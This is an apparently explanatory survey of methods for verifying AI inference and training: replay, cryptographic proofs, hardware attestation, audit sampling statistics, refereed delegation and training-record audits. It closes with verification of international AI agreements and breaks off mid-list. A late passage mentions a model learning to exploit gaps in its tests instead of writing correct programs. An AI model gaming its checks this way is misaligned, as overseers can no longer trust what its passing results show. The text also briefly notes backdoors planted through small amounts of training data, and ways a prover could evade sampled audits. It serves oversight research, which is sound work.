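Some researchers propose a separate security processor with a public design, in a sealed case that erases its keys if anyone opens it. Both sides could study the design and watch the factory. No such device is ready, and the researchers say that reaching a high standard of physical security could take several years. Ansari suggests the more modest aim of hardware that shows signs of tampering. Inspectors could check it much as they check seals at nuclear sites.

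### Choosing between the three methods

Replay is the best choice when the verifier may hold the weights, because it doesn't require special chips or trust in the prover's equations. Attestation suits a customer who wants protection from a cloud provider and is willing to trust the chip maker. Of the three, only proofs let an outsider check a secret model without trusting anyone's hardware. In September 2026, Ansari estimated that proofs were five to ten years from commercial use because their overhead was orders of magnitude too high. The figures from *Sable* two months later make that estimate look pessimistic for audits of a small sample, but not for proofs of every answer.

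| | Replay | Cryptographic proof | Attestation |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the verifier must trust | Its own machine and software | The circuit, the checking software and standard cryptography | The chip makers' keys and firmware, the site's physical security and the measured code |
| What stays secret | Nothing from the machine that does the replay, which needs the weights and the text | The weights, if the proof is zero-knowledge; usually not the model's design | The weights and the text, as long as the hardware holds |
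| Cost | One more run of each checked answer, often as a cheaper prefill | About 40 to 90 times the run, in the best 2026 systems | About 20% on an H100, as *IMMACULATE* reports |
| Maturity in late 2026 | Works today on open models | Research prototypes, for models of up to 401 billion parameters | Chips and some cloud services on sale; not adequate against a state |

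## How many runs must be checked, and what that costs

Replaying every answer would take a large part of the computing used to produce them, so verifiers check a random sample. If a prover has billions of records, a few thousand checks will usually catch it if it falsifies one record in a thousand, but are very unlikely to catch it if it falsifies only one record in total.

### The detection formula

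Suppose a share p of the prover's records is false and the verifier picks k records at random. Each pick has a chance of 1 − p of landing on a true record. The chance that all k picks do so is (1 − p)ᵏ, so the chance of finding at least one false record is

P(detect) = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Cankaya works out a case in which 0.1% of records are false and the verifier checks 3,200 of them. The chance that none of those is false is 0.999³²⁰⁰, or about 4%, so the verifier catches the prover about 96% of the time.

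The total number of records does not appear in the formula. If one record in a thousand is false, a random pick has the same chance of finding a false one among a million records as among a billion. The total matters only when the sample is a large part of it, and then the verifier's chance of success is slightly higher than the formula gives. With 10,000 records, 10 of them false, 3,200 checks find at least one false record about 98% of the time.

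The table follows Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026), a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The last column gives the largest false share that is still plausible after every check in an audit passes.

| Records checked | Detection if 1% are false | Detection if 0.1% are false | Upper limit on the false share after a clean audit (95% confidence) |
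|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% | 2.95% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% | 0.99% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 63% | 0.30% |
| 3,000 | almost 100% | 95% | 0.10% |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | 99.995% | 0.03% |

If more than 0.10% of the records were false, 3,000 checks would all pass less than 5% of the time. Dividing 3 by the number of checks gives a quick estimate of this limit. The same arithmetic applies to cryptographic proofs. Cankaya calculates that 100 GPUs out of a fleet of 200,000 could prove about 11,000 answers a day at zkLLM's speed, enough to rule out a false share above 0.028%.

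### When the checks are not independent

The formula assumes that each pick is independent of the others. In Cankaya's cost estimate, the 3,200 records are all 64 sequences from each of 50 batches. This makes little difference if the false records are scattered at random. But some kinds of cheating affect a whole batch at once, such as running it on modified software. All 64 sequences are then false together or true together, and the 3,200 checks are worth only 50:

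1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 5%

To get back to 96% by checking whole batches, the verifier would need to check 3,200 batches, or 204,800 sequences. It would do better to check one sequence from each of 3,200 batches. This should be possible because a sequence's results depend on how many other requests are in its batch, but not on what those requests contain. On a GPU, the verifier would have to fill each batch with dummy requests to get the same order of addition, which wastes most of the computation. An emulator could apply that order to the chosen sequence alone.

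By the deterrence rule given earlier, a 96% chance of detection deters a prover unless its gain from cheating is about 24 times the penalty. At a 5% chance of detection, the penalty must be more than 19 times the gain to deter it. If the cheating continues, repeated audits make detection more likely. A verifier that audits 50 new batches every day has about a 78% chance of finding a false one within a month.

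### Missed faults and false alarms

The formula also assumes that every check on a false record exposes it. If only a fraction q of such checks do, p becomes p × q. With a statistical test that detects one false record in ten, 3,200 checks catch a prover with 0.1% false records only 27% of the time. Exact replay can also miss false records. As described earlier, batch size leaves no trace in the prefill of a long prompt, so no number of replays of that prefill would reveal a false batch size.

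False alarms build up in the same way. If one honest record in 10,000 fails its replay because of a technical fault, a verifier that makes 3,200 checks a day will have at least one false alarm on 27% of days. Cankaya's examples of such faults are cosmic rays that flip a bit in memory and auditing software that misjudges an unusual case. Treating every fault as cheating will soon make the arrangement unworkable, but if the verifier readily excuses mismatches, a prover can pass off cheating as a technical fault. Cankaya wants the two sides to measure the usual rate of false alarms in advance and agree on how to investigate a mismatch.

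### One false record in a billion

The total number of records can be left out of the formula only if the share of false records stays fixed. A prover that needs a fixed number of false records is harder to catch when it has more honest records to hide them among. If one of a billion records is false, 32,000 checks have about a 0.003% chance of finding it. The verifier would have to check 950 million records for a 95% chance.

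Replaying a random sample of runs therefore works against cheating that must be repeated many times. A provider that substitutes a cheaper model saves little money unless it does so often, and a thief who hides a model's weights in ordinary replies needs an enormous number of replies. But a prover may need only one false record to conceal a forbidden answer, such as one that helps someone build a weapon, and random replay will almost certainly miss that record.

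### The verifier's bill

The standard estimate of the arithmetic in a forward pass is

operations ≈ 2 × N × T

where N is the number of weights that each token passes through and T is the number of tokens. The 2 is there because each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token. For a mixture-of-experts model, N counts only the weights in use, so a model with 100 billion active weights needs about 200 billion operations per token.

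Cankaya takes the length of an average request from figures published by OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests on to many models. In late 2025, the average request had about 5,400 prompt tokens and 600 answer tokens. Replaying 3,200 such requests takes about 3.8 × 10¹⁸ operations, which is about one part in 100,000 of the computation needed for OpenRouter's daily traffic if all of it went to models of that size.

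A verifier with the right GPUs could rerun the whole sample in less than three chip-hours, though a model this large has to be spread over several chips. This assumes H100s running at 40% of their peak speed, which is about 10¹⁵ operations per second in BF16.

Cankaya's estimate is for a verifier that has only ordinary processors. Spread over a day, the work comes to 44 trillion operations per second. A current AMD server processor can do about 27 trillion at its peak, and Cankaya assumes that it sustains 60% of that, so three processors would be enough. For a pessimistic case with ten times as many requests, each 100,000 tokens long, Cankaya estimates about 275 processors. Cankaya seems to assume peak speed here. At 60% of peak, the pessimistic case would need about 457.

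Both figures count only the model's own arithmetic. Cankaya estimates that imitating a GPU's rounding step by step multiplies them by at least ten. That gives a range from about 30 processors to several thousand. The formula also omits the part of attention that compares tokens with each other, which takes more computation as the text gets longer. In a model with 8,192 activations per token and ordinary attention, this part takes as much computation as the feed-forward blocks at a context of about 25,000 tokens. It would therefore add substantially to the computation for the 100,000-token requests, though less in the many newer models that compare each token with only some of the others.

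If the prover commits to a record of every forward pass, the verifier can sample single passes instead of whole answers and so make more independent checks with the same amount of computation. But checking a pass from the middle of an answer requires the KV cache, which the prover must have stored or the verifier must rebuild from the earlier text.

### What prefill saves

The prefill shortcut described earlier reduces the GPU time needed for a replay, but not the number of operations. It speeds up only the replay of the answer, because the original server also processed the prompt in prefill.

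Suppose decoding a token takes four times as much chip time as prefilling one, which is within the range that Karvonen and colleagues give. The average OpenRouter request then takes 5,400 + 4 × 600 = 7,800 units of chip time on the original server and 5,400 + 600 = 6,000 in the replay, which is 23% less. When a reasoning model turns a prompt of 1,000 tokens into an answer of 10,000, the original run takes 41,000 units and the replay takes 11,000, which is 73% less.

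The shortcut of replaying in prefill also loses some evidence. Cankaya generated text in decode at various batch sizes and replayed it in prefill on the same type of chip. A wrongly declared batch size produced a mismatch no larger than the background difference. To check the batch size, a verifier has to repeat the additions in decode's order, which on a GPU takes as much GPU time as decode. An emulator could in principle avoid this because the text is already finished, so it can process all the positions together, one layer at a time, while still adding in decode's order.

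### The prover's records

The extra records that exact replay needs are small. Besides the batch sizes, the prover keeps a hash for each record, which takes 32 bytes with SHA-256. If the verifier can only compare results approximately, the prover keeps activation fingerprints, which typically take 5 to 20 bytes per token.

The text itself takes up much more space than the hashes. The verifier holds only hashes, so the prover has to keep the inputs and outputs, or be able to regenerate them exactly, for as long as an audit is possible. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* (2026), estimates the volume for a unit of 256 H100s, using throughput figures published by DeepSeek. The unit produces about 385,000 tokens per second. Services usually send each token in a wrapper of formatting text, which brings it to about 250 bytes, so the unit sends out 96 megabytes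 per second, or about 8 terabytes a day. A data center with 200,000 GPUs would send out about 6.5 petabytes a day.

Cankaya expects that provers could store this traffic indefinitely, although laws on keeping customers' data vary. Most of the traffic is the same wrapper repeated for every token, so it should compress well. The prover can't avoid a check by losing the text, because under Cankaya's proposed rules a missing record counts as a failed audit.

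### Settling a dispute step by step

A verifier can also sample at random within a single computation. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, have the prover commit to the values computed inside the network. The verifier checks one value against the values that fed into it, picks one of those at random, and repeats the check along a path through the network. They tested the method on several models, including Llama-2-7B. It works well for detecting a substituted model, whose values differ almost everywhere, but it will usually miss a single altered value because a path covers only a tiny part of the network.

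If two parties have run the same computation and disagree about the result, a referee can find the fault without relying on luck. *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers* (Canetti, Riva and Rothblum, 2011) introduces this method, called refereed delegation, for customers of cloud computing. The customer gives the same job to several servers and is guaranteed to find the correct answer as long as at least one is honest.

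Suppose the job has a million steps. An answer of 1,000 tokens from a model with 1,000 operations per forward pass would be about that long. Each party commits to a hash of the computation's full state after every step. They agree on the state at the start and disagree at the end, so somewhere in between there is a step that both begin from the same state and finish in different ones. The referee finds it by halving the range:

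1. It compares the two hashes for step 500,000. They match, so it looks in the second half.
2. It compares the hashes for step 750,000. They differ, so it looks between 500,000 and 750,000.
3. It compares the hashes for step 625,000. They differ again, so it looks between 500,000 and 625,000.
4. It continues until only one step is left.

Twenty rounds are enough, because 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million. The referee then asks for the state before the disputed step, checks it against the hash that both parties gave, and runs that one step. At least one party's result must be wrong. If one party is honest, all its hashes come from the true computation, so the referee's result will match that party's and show that the other's is wrong.

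The guarantee holds only if at least one server is honest. If two servers give the same wrong answer, no dispute arises. If they give different wrong answers, the referee exposes one server and may accept the other's answer.

Refereed delegation also requires results that match to the last bit. If two honest parties rounded differently, their hashes would differ from the first affected operation onward. The referee would run the disputed step, get a result that matches at most one of them, and blame an honest party.

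### Verde

Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025) adapted the method to neural networks in *Verde*. Most of them work at Gensyn, a company that develops ways to spread machine learning over computers it doesn't control. They describe the method mainly for training, but it also works for inference. It narrows the dispute to one training or inference step, then to one operator in that step, such as a single matrix multiplication.

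Verde has the parties send up to about 100 hashes at a time instead of searching by halves, because hashes are short and each extra round takes time. With 100 hashes per round, searching a million steps would take three rounds instead of 20. The parties save only some of the states during the original run and recompute the disputed stretch when they need more detail. With 20 saved states per level, they repeat less than 6% of the work after a dispute. With 100, they repeat about 1%, but storing the weights of an 8-billion-parameter model 100 times takes a few terabytes.

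To find the faulty operator, each party lists a hash for every operator in the disputed step, covering its type, inputs and outputs. The referee looks for the first entry where the lists differ. If the parties disagree about the operator's type or how it is connected, the referee can check the model's design. If they disagree about an input, the referee can trace it back to an operator or saved state that both have already accepted. The referee needs to do a calculation only if the parties agree on the inputs but disagree on the output. Arun and colleagues estimate that this takes about a hundredth of the computing needed to run the model.

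The RepOps library fixes the order of addition in each operator so that honest parties get matching results on different GPUs. On an A100, inference with RepOps took 58% longer for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and 98% longer for one with 8 billion. Since two parties have to run everything, verifying the larger model takes about four times the GPU time of an ordinary run. Both RepOps and the baseline use FP32, which is slower than the BF16 that most services use, so the slowdown relative to those services is larger. RepOps also works on only one GPU at a time, which rules out the largest models.

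Even at four times the original computation, refereed delegation takes much less work than proving every answer, and unlike sampling it covers rare events as well as habitual cheating. But it at least doubles the computation even if nobody cheats, while checking a sample of 3,200 records adds almost nothing to the computation of a large service.

### EigenAI

In *EigenAI*, Alves, Stephens and colleagues (2026) avoid running every request twice by accepting each answer unless someone challenges it. Their company, Eigen Labs, builds services on the Ethereum blockchain. An operator puts down a deposit, answers the request, and publishes the encrypted request and answer with a signed receipt. Anyone can challenge the result within a fixed period. A committee of verifiers then reruns the request in protected hardware and votes on whether every byte matches. If fewer than two-thirds vote that it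 does, the operator loses its deposit. The committee repeats the whole request instead of searching for the faulty step, because a single answer is short enough to regenerate in full.

Alves and colleagues write that one honest verifier is enough to detect fraud. That verifier can't decide the case alone, though, and their protocol assumes that verifiers holding at least two-thirds of the deposited money are honest. In the protocol of Canetti and colleagues, the referee checks the disputed step itself, so one honest server wins the dispute however many others are dishonest.

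The system also depends on someone making a challenge. If the deposit is ten times what an operator could gain by cheating, cheating is unprofitable only when the chance of a successful challenge exceeds one in eleven. Small groups of verifiers can keep that chance up by rerunning a random sample of published answers, but then the limits of sampling apply again.

Everyone must use the same type of GPU. In 10,000 runs on two H100 machines, every hash matched, and changing the batch size by 20% made no difference. No hashes matched between an A100 and an H100. The reproducible kernels added about 1.8% to the response time, far less than RepOps adds, because RepOps has to give the same results on different chips.

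An auditor could combine sampling with the search for a faulty step by replaying a few thousand records and calling in a referee only after a mismatch, so nobody would have to run the whole service twice. The referee could identify the operation that went wrong, but the error might be accidental. During testing, Alves and colleagues found runs that differed because of faulty memory, and they now require operators to turn on error correction.

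## Replaying training to check how a model was made

The checks described so far take a model's weights as given. A verifier could confirm every answer a model produces and still not know what data the developer trained it on or how much computing the training took. Some rules depend on these facts, such as the EU AI Act's threshold of about 10²⁵ training operations for models it treats as a systemic risk. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, point out that regulators have to rely on developers' own reports. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, examine international limits on the size of training runs, which would also need independent checks.

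An auditor of training tests a claim of the form

final weights = Train(W₀, D, M)

where W₀ stands for the starting weights, D for the training data in the order of use, and M for everything else needed to repeat the run, such as the code, settings and seeds. Repeating the whole run would take as much computing as the original, so verifiers look for ways to check parts of it.

### One training step

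The smallest example is a model that multiplies its input by a single weight, w. Suppose w is 2 and the training data pair the input 3 with the correct output 9.

1. The forward pass computes 2 × 3 = 6. The loss, which measures the error, is the squared difference: (6 − 9)² = 9.
2. The backward pass works out how the loss responds to a small change in w. This number, the gradient, is 2 × (6 − 9) × 3 = −18, so increasing w reduces the loss.
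3. The weight update subtracts the gradient times a small number called the learning rate. With a rate of 0.01, w becomes 2.18. The model now outputs 6.54, and the loss falls to about 6.05.

A language model goes through the same cycle with billions of weights. Its loss measures how unlikely it considered the token that actually came next, and each step averages the gradient over a batch of training texts. With η for the learning rate and g for the averaged gradient, the basic update is

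Wₜ₊₁ = Wₜ − η · gₜ

Developers usually train with an optimizer such as Adam, which also uses running averages from earlier steps. They regularly save a checkpoint, a copy of the weights and these averages, so they can resume after a crash. A verifier can load one checkpoint, train on the recorded batches, and compare the result with the next checkpoint. If a run has 100,000 steps and a checkpoint every 1,000, replaying one segment between consecutive checkpoints takes 1% of the original computing. Each segment must start from the checkpoint where the previous one ended, so the segments form a chain back to the starting weights.

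### Proof-of-Learning and its critics

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposed this kind of replay mainly to settle disputes over ownership. A thief who copies finished weights doesn't have the record of how they were trained. The owner's record contains the checkpoints, the data points used in each batch, hashes of the data, and the settings. The verifier first tests statistically whether the starting weights look random. Then, for each pass through the data, it replays the segments in which the weights changed most, because the team expected forgeries to contain large jumps. It accepts a segment if the recomputed weights are within a fixed distance of the recorded ones.

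The verifier needs this tolerance because rounding differences build up during training. Jia and colleagues measured the resulting error on two small image classifiers as a fraction of the distance between two models trained independently from scratch. Replaying a single step gave an error of 0.001. Repeating a whole run of 78,000 steps gave about 0.96, so the repeat was almost as far from the original as an independently trained model would be. On one of the classifiers, PyTorch's deterministic settings reduced the error to about 0.57, but they slowed training considerably and lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point.

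The scheme was supposed to be secure because forging a record would take at least as much computing as training the model. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022) showed that this was false. An earlier forgery by another group worked only with some settings, and a verifier could block it by using shorter segments. The new attack exploited the fixed tolerance. If the weights barely move between checkpoints, the replay error stays within the tolerance whatever the data. These forgeries took almost no computing and passed even when the verifier replayed every segment. In a second attack, the forger did a few genuine updates, large enough for the verifier to select them, and made up the rest.

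Choosing segments at random would stop the second attack but not the first. Fang and colleagues conclude that proving such a scheme secure requires a better theory of how training behaves, but they see promise in making the prover commit to its data in advance.

### Chips that log their weights

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) adapted the idea for governments that want to enforce rules on large training runs (Chinchilla is a language model from 2022). A dishonest developer is a stronger opponent than a thief because it has the genuine training record and may be willing to spend more on a false one than the original training cost. Some forgeries are trivial. For example, the developer could claim that its finished weights were the random starting point and that no training had happened.

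In Shavit's design, the chips' built-in software interrupts them at random moments, copies the part of the model in memory, and stores a hash of the copy. The developer keeps a transcript of each run, including its data, settings and checkpoints. Inspectors visit a random sample of chips, look for signs of tampering and collect the hashes. The developer must then provide a transcript that leads to each hashed snapshot, and the verifier replays selected segments.

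Two rules make transcripts harder to fake. The developer must generate the starting weights with a known random generator and a short seed, so it can't present one long run as several short ones. It must also commit to its data and settings before training starts, when it doesn't yet know which weights a chip will log.

The number of inspections needed depends on the size of the run and the number of chips. Suppose the limit is about 10²⁵ operations and a developer with 100,000 H100s secretly uses twice that in a training run. Only snapshots from the second half of the run are evidence of a violation, because the developer could have stopped at the limit. The second half takes about 115,000 chip-days at full speed, or 3,800 chips for 30 days. If each chip logs a snapshot every ten days on average, 95% of those chips will have logged at least one. Inspecting one of the developer's chips at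 random then has about a 3.6% chance of finding such a snapshot, and about 63 inspections a month give a 90% chance of catching the run. Covering 10 million faster chips worldwide would take about 232,000 inspections a year. Shavit estimates this would require 232 inspectors, slightly fewer than the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

Shavit presents this as a design with open problems. Many chips already in use lack the necessary security features, and the logging software has to find where the weights are stored in memory, which varies between programs. The replay also exposes the developer's data and weights, so it has to take place on a cluster that both sides trust. Scher and Thiergart call such shared infrastructure "a tall order". Shavit's design also lacked a secure method for checking transcripts, which was still an unsolved research problem.

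### Traces that the data leave

A few months later, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, developed cheaper tests to use alongside replay. They noticed that a model is unusually good at predicting texts it has just been trained on, and that this advantage fades as training continues. They measure it for a text d and weights W as

M(d, W) = (average loss on texts kept out of training) − (loss on d)

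If the transcript is true, M should jump at the checkpoint right after the segment that contained d. Experiments with GPT-2 and Pythia models showed this pattern, and it was clearer in a Pythia model with 1 billion parameters than in one with 70 million. A verifier can check every segment because it needs to test only a small sample of texts from each. A developer who made up a checkpoint without training on the declared data would be unlikely to reproduce the jump.

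The test can also estimate how much of the declared data the developer skipped. The verifier measures how M changes between two checkpoints and finds the level below which 10% of the texts kept out of training fall. Suppose only 1% of the texts used in training normally fall below that level. If the developer skipped half a segment, about 5.5% of the declared texts would fall below it. Dividing 5.5% by 10% gives 55%, an upper estimate of the share skipped.

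Choi and colleagues also fix the starting weights and the order of the data with seeds that the developer commits to beforehand. This makes it harder for the developer to pick a convenient starting point or invent data that steer the weights towards a desired result. They report that the tests caught all the known attacks on Proof-of-Learning and added as little as 1.3% to the computing used for training.

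They don't claim that the tests are provably secure, and they expect a verifier to miss a change that affects only a few data points. This matters for safety because a small amount of data can be enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers. The jump in M is evidence that the model trained on the declared texts, but the verifier has to replay the segment to check that it trained on nothing else.

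### Making training runs match exactly

The attack on the fixed tolerance would fail if honest replays matched to the last bit. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh worked on this in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024). DeepSeek's reproducible training kernels and Verde, both described above, came later.

The slowdown from deterministic training has shrunk a good deal since 2021. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues trained a Llama model with 7 billion parameters on eight H100s, choosing a deterministic version of each operation separately instead of using PyTorch's general setting. Training took 1.6% longer with texts of 2,048 tokens and 8.2% longer with texts of 8,192. Most of the extra time went into the backward pass of attention, where many cores add to the same gradients. The deterministic version of that operation alone takes 23% to 82% longer, with a larger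 slowdown for longer texts. They report that a newer scheduling method, DASH, runs 1.28 times as fast as the earlier deterministic version.

These measurements cover only one way of dividing the work. In the largest runs, developers also split each layer among the chips in a machine, and the chips must then add up their partial results. Making these additions reproducible reduced communication speed by at least 64% in tests. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think a custom kernel could avoid most of this loss, but they haven't built one.

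### Auditing a fine-tuning service

Many companies pay a cloud provider to fine-tune a closed model, which means training it further on the customer's data. The customer never sees the weights and can't tell whether the provider did the work. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes AFTUNE, a system that lets the customer check samples of the training inside a protected environment on the provider's processors.

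Such an environment may not have enough memory for a whole model, so AFTUNE divides the training into blocks, for example four layers over 16 steps. The provider hashes the activations and gradients that cross the edges of each group of layers at every step. It also hashes the weights and optimizer averages at the first and last step of each block, and sends all the hashes to the customer, who later picks some blocks at random. For each one, the protected environment checks the stored numbers against the hashes, repeats the calculations, and checks that the results match within a tolerance. Neighbouring blocks share the same edge values, so the provider can't make up each block separately.

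With Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.1-8B, training took 11% to 36% longer, depending on block size. It produced 131 to 304 gigabytes of records for every 2,048 training examples, and checking one block took 21 to 122 seconds.

On the Llama model, checking 5% of the blocks gave a 99.3% chance of catching a provider that skipped half the steps. But a provider that altered 10% of the weights at one step might affect only one block, and the customer would have to check half of all blocks for a 50% chance of finding the alteration. Using smaller blocks and still checking half of them raised that chance to 75%, because the same alteration then affected two blocks.

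AFTUNE can check inference in the same way, using the activations at the edges between groups of layers. However, Jin and colleagues found that in BF16 some deliberate changes to the activations were large enough to alter the model's answer but no bigger than ordinary rounding errors, so a check that tolerates rounding errors would miss them. They therefore recommend at least FP32 for inference, although it is slower. In training, the attacks they tried needed changes to the weights that were orders of magnitude larger than the rounding errors, even in BF16, but someone may still find an attack that needs smaller changes.

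### A design for proving the largest runs

In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues published a design for checking the first and usually longest phase of training, pre-training, without showing the auditor the model or its data. It works as follows:

1. Before training, the developer publishes a hash that covers the model's design, the data and the starting weights.
2. At every step, the chips hash six sets of intermediate numbers in each layer. Devices on the cables between machines separately hash the traffic.
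3. The auditor picks a step and a random selection of numbers from it.
4. The developer loads the stored weights, repeats the step, and produces a zero-knowledge proof that the selected numbers match the published hashes and follow from the declared calculation.

The proof covers the BF16 and FP32 arithmetic that the chips performed, so it avoids the mismatch with integer versions described earlier. Checking only samples keeps the amount of computation manageable. If 1% of the numbers in a matrix are wrong, the probability that 4,605 random checks miss them all is about 10⁻²⁰. A change to far fewer numbers could still go undetected. The devices on the cables make it harder to commit to a run that never happened, but they can't monitor traffic between chips inside the same machine.

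For a model with 405 billion parameters and a training budget of $100 million, the team estimates that training would cost 2% to 10% more, mostly because of the deterministic kernels. Proving one complete step would take 1,024 GPUs about seven hours and cost about $14,000. A full programme of audits, mostly much smaller checks, would cost about $326,000. The team measured the slowdown from deterministic kernels on the smaller model, but the other figures are largely calculations for a system that doesn't exist yet.

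The team expects a working version to take about three years and lists 13 open problems. The riskiest is proving the backward pass of a full language model in the chips' own arithmetic, which nobody had yet done. If that is impossible, the protocol will need a new design. The auditor would also have to tell hardware faults from cheating. The team expects 100 to 1,000 undetected calculation errors in a run of this size, which takes about 10 million GPU-hours. The design also leaves out mixture-of-experts models and reinforcement learning.

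### Why reinforcement learning is harder to replay

Pre-training data exist before the run starts. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers during the run, a program or another model scores them, and the developer updates the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The training data therefore depend on the model's changing weights, and Shavit noted that this prevents the developer from committing to the data before the run.

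A developer can commit to the prompts, seeds and scoring rules instead of the answers the model generates during training. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues point out that the weights and seeds then determine the answers, as long as the arithmetic is reproducible. If another model does the scoring, that model needs its own training record. They suggest starting with mathematics and programming tasks, where a fixed rule can decide whether an answer is right.

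Timing makes replay harder in large systems. Many machines write answers while others update the weights, so by the time a long answer is finished, the version that wrote it may be several updates old. Which answers end up in which batch depends on which machines finish first. The record therefore has to include which version wrote each answer and the order in which the answers arrived. If the weights changed partway through an answer, the record has to mark where. The verifier also needs every version it wants to check, either from storage or by replaying the updates since the last checkpoint. The weights of a 405-billion-parameter model take up 810 gigabytes, so storing every version soon requires a lot of space.

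The verifier can't replay tools outside the developer's control. If the model searched the web during training, the same search may give different results a week later. The developer can save what the tool returned, and the verifier can feed the saved text to the model. This confirms how the model continued from that text, but not that the tool returned it. To confirm that, the verifier would need separate evidence, such as a signed response from the tool's operator or hashes of the network traffic.

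### What a training record can establish

A verified record would show an auditor which data went into the model. Choi and colleagues argue that this helps auditors decide what to test, for example if the data include many texts on writing software exploits. But the record doesn't make the data trustworthy. If someone planted harmful examples before the developer committed to the data, the replay will still match the record, and the auditor will have to find those examples by examining the data.

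The record also shows how much computation the training used. In Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues' design, each proof includes a running total of operations, and the proof fails if the total exceeds the declared limit. If a developer tried to evade this limit by training on twice as much data as it declared, half the steps would contain data not covered by the published hash, and seven random checks would catch the developer 99% of the time.

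A training record that runs unbroken from random starting weights to the finished model leaves little room for undeclared training. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), which proposes a public trust that would license training data, raises the concern that a developer could train first on data it has scraped privately and then on the trust's data. A record of only the second stage would still replay correctly. To rule this out, Jia and colleagues require either random starting weights or a verified record for the earlier model. Their test for randomness is sensitive enough that one of their image classifiers failed it after an average of seven training steps, when it was still barely better than guessing. Someone also has to check that the weights in use match the last checkpoint, because a developer could train the model further after the audit.

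Even a complete and correct training record does not show what the model learned. Suppose a developer rewards a model whenever a program it writes passes a set of tests. The model may learn to write correct programs or to exploit gaps in the tests, and the replay would match the record in either case.

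## Replay as a check on international AI agreements

Rival states that agree to limit AI will want evidence of each other's compliance. Replay could provide some of it, but would be harder than in a commercial audit because each side may distrust the other's chips, software and inspectors, and the records contain business secrets and customers' messages. No such agreement exists yet, so researchers have been designing checks for rules that one might contain.

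### Rules that replay could support

Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* gives three examples of claims an inspector might have to check: that certain chips only run finished models and do no training, that the model on certain chips has passed agreed evaluations, and that a training run follows agreed code and data. Amodo is a hardware engineering firm that builds prototypes for such checks.

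Replay could help with all of these. If an inspector can reproduce a sample of a data center's outputs by running an approved model on the recorded inputs, those outputs did not come from a training run or an unapproved model. Replaying segments of a training run similarly checks whether it used the declared code and data.

A rule that requires evaluation before deployment combines replay with testing. Baker and colleagues give the example of tests that measure how much a new model would increase access to weapons of mass destruction. Evaluators run the tests on one set of weights, and replay can then show whether users' answers come from the same weights. Baker and colleagues leave it to other research to determine whether a good test result makes the model safe enough to deploy.

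A limit on the size of training runs is harder to check by replay. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China limit the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run, and track AI chips to verify compliance. Replay can confirm the total for a declared run, but a developer that breaks the limit can leave the run undeclared.

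Cankaya has a longer list of possible rules. Developers would keep their models' written reasoning readable and report every system during and after training. They would get approval before using a system, even inside the company. The rules would also forbid some uses, such as fraud, covert influence campaigns and, for people without clearance, help with dangerous weapons. Cankaya argues that totals, such as the operations in a training run or the share of computing used for training, provide too little information to check rules like these. He therefore wants evidence that identifies every forward pass, so that inspectors could later check each one against any rule, and asks readers whether this is trying to do too much. It may be too much for an agreement that only stops or caps training.

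### Four tasks and six layers

Baker and colleagues divide the checking of an agreement into four tasks:

- 1A: check that declared models and outputs were produced as claimed.
- 1B: check that declared models, data and code have the required properties, for example by running evaluations.
- 2A: check that the declarations account for all use of known data centers.
- 2B: check that nobody has hidden data centers, or large scattered collections of chips that could serve the same purpose.

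Replay is a method for task 1A. It also supports 1B, because evaluators need to know that they are testing the right model. It does not help with 2B, but it can contribute to 2A if inspectors control the cables. Every message leaving the data center would then have to follow from an approved computation, which would make it hard to get the results of a secret computation out.

The RAND team limited its study to uses of thousands of high-end chips for several months, and drew on earlier research and 18 interviews with experts. It proposes six layers of verification:

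| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | The chips log traces of their own activity for confidential analysis | Unsolved technical problems and suppliers that one side doesn't trust |
| Network taps | Devices copy the data that chips exchange, and analysts compare it with the declarations | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware next to the chips |
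| Analog sensors | Trusted machines repeat declared work, and power meters or similar sensors show whether it adds up to the expected total | Needs separate trusted clusters and newly made sensors |
| Whistleblower programs | Staff report violations through protected channels | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews of personnel | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Depends on how well people can lie |
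| National intelligence | Agencies collect evidence from people, computers and signals | More adversarial, and hard for third parties to check |

A complete version of any one layer could in principle cover all four tasks, so states that use several would have a fallback if one fails. Repeated computation can be used in the tap and sensor layers. For the sensor layer, *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tests whether a GPU's electric current reveals undeclared training.

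The layers that rely on people need the least preparation. In July 2025, Baker and colleagues expected that a state could probably evade the technical layers until research had made substantial progress. The United Nations brief *Verification of Frontier AI* (June 2025) was more optimistic. It lists how computing is divided between training and inference, and where training data comes from, among the things that inspectors could verify immediately or in the near future. Methods for verifying these exist, but few have been tested against a state determined to evade them.

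### One request through Cankaya's system

Cankaya's design for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) combines taps with replay. It assumes that the inspected government and all its companies work together to hide a violation, while the inspecting government and its companies try to steal the weights. The system has to work in existing data centers within weeks or months. It should cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%.

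Suppose a customer asks a model to summarize a contract. The model runs on a group of a few hundred chips that can communicate with the outside only through tapped cables. The tap does the same thing with all traffic, at all times:

1. The request comes in over a tapped cable and the answer goes out the same way, mixed with file transfers, maintenance commands and other customers' requests.
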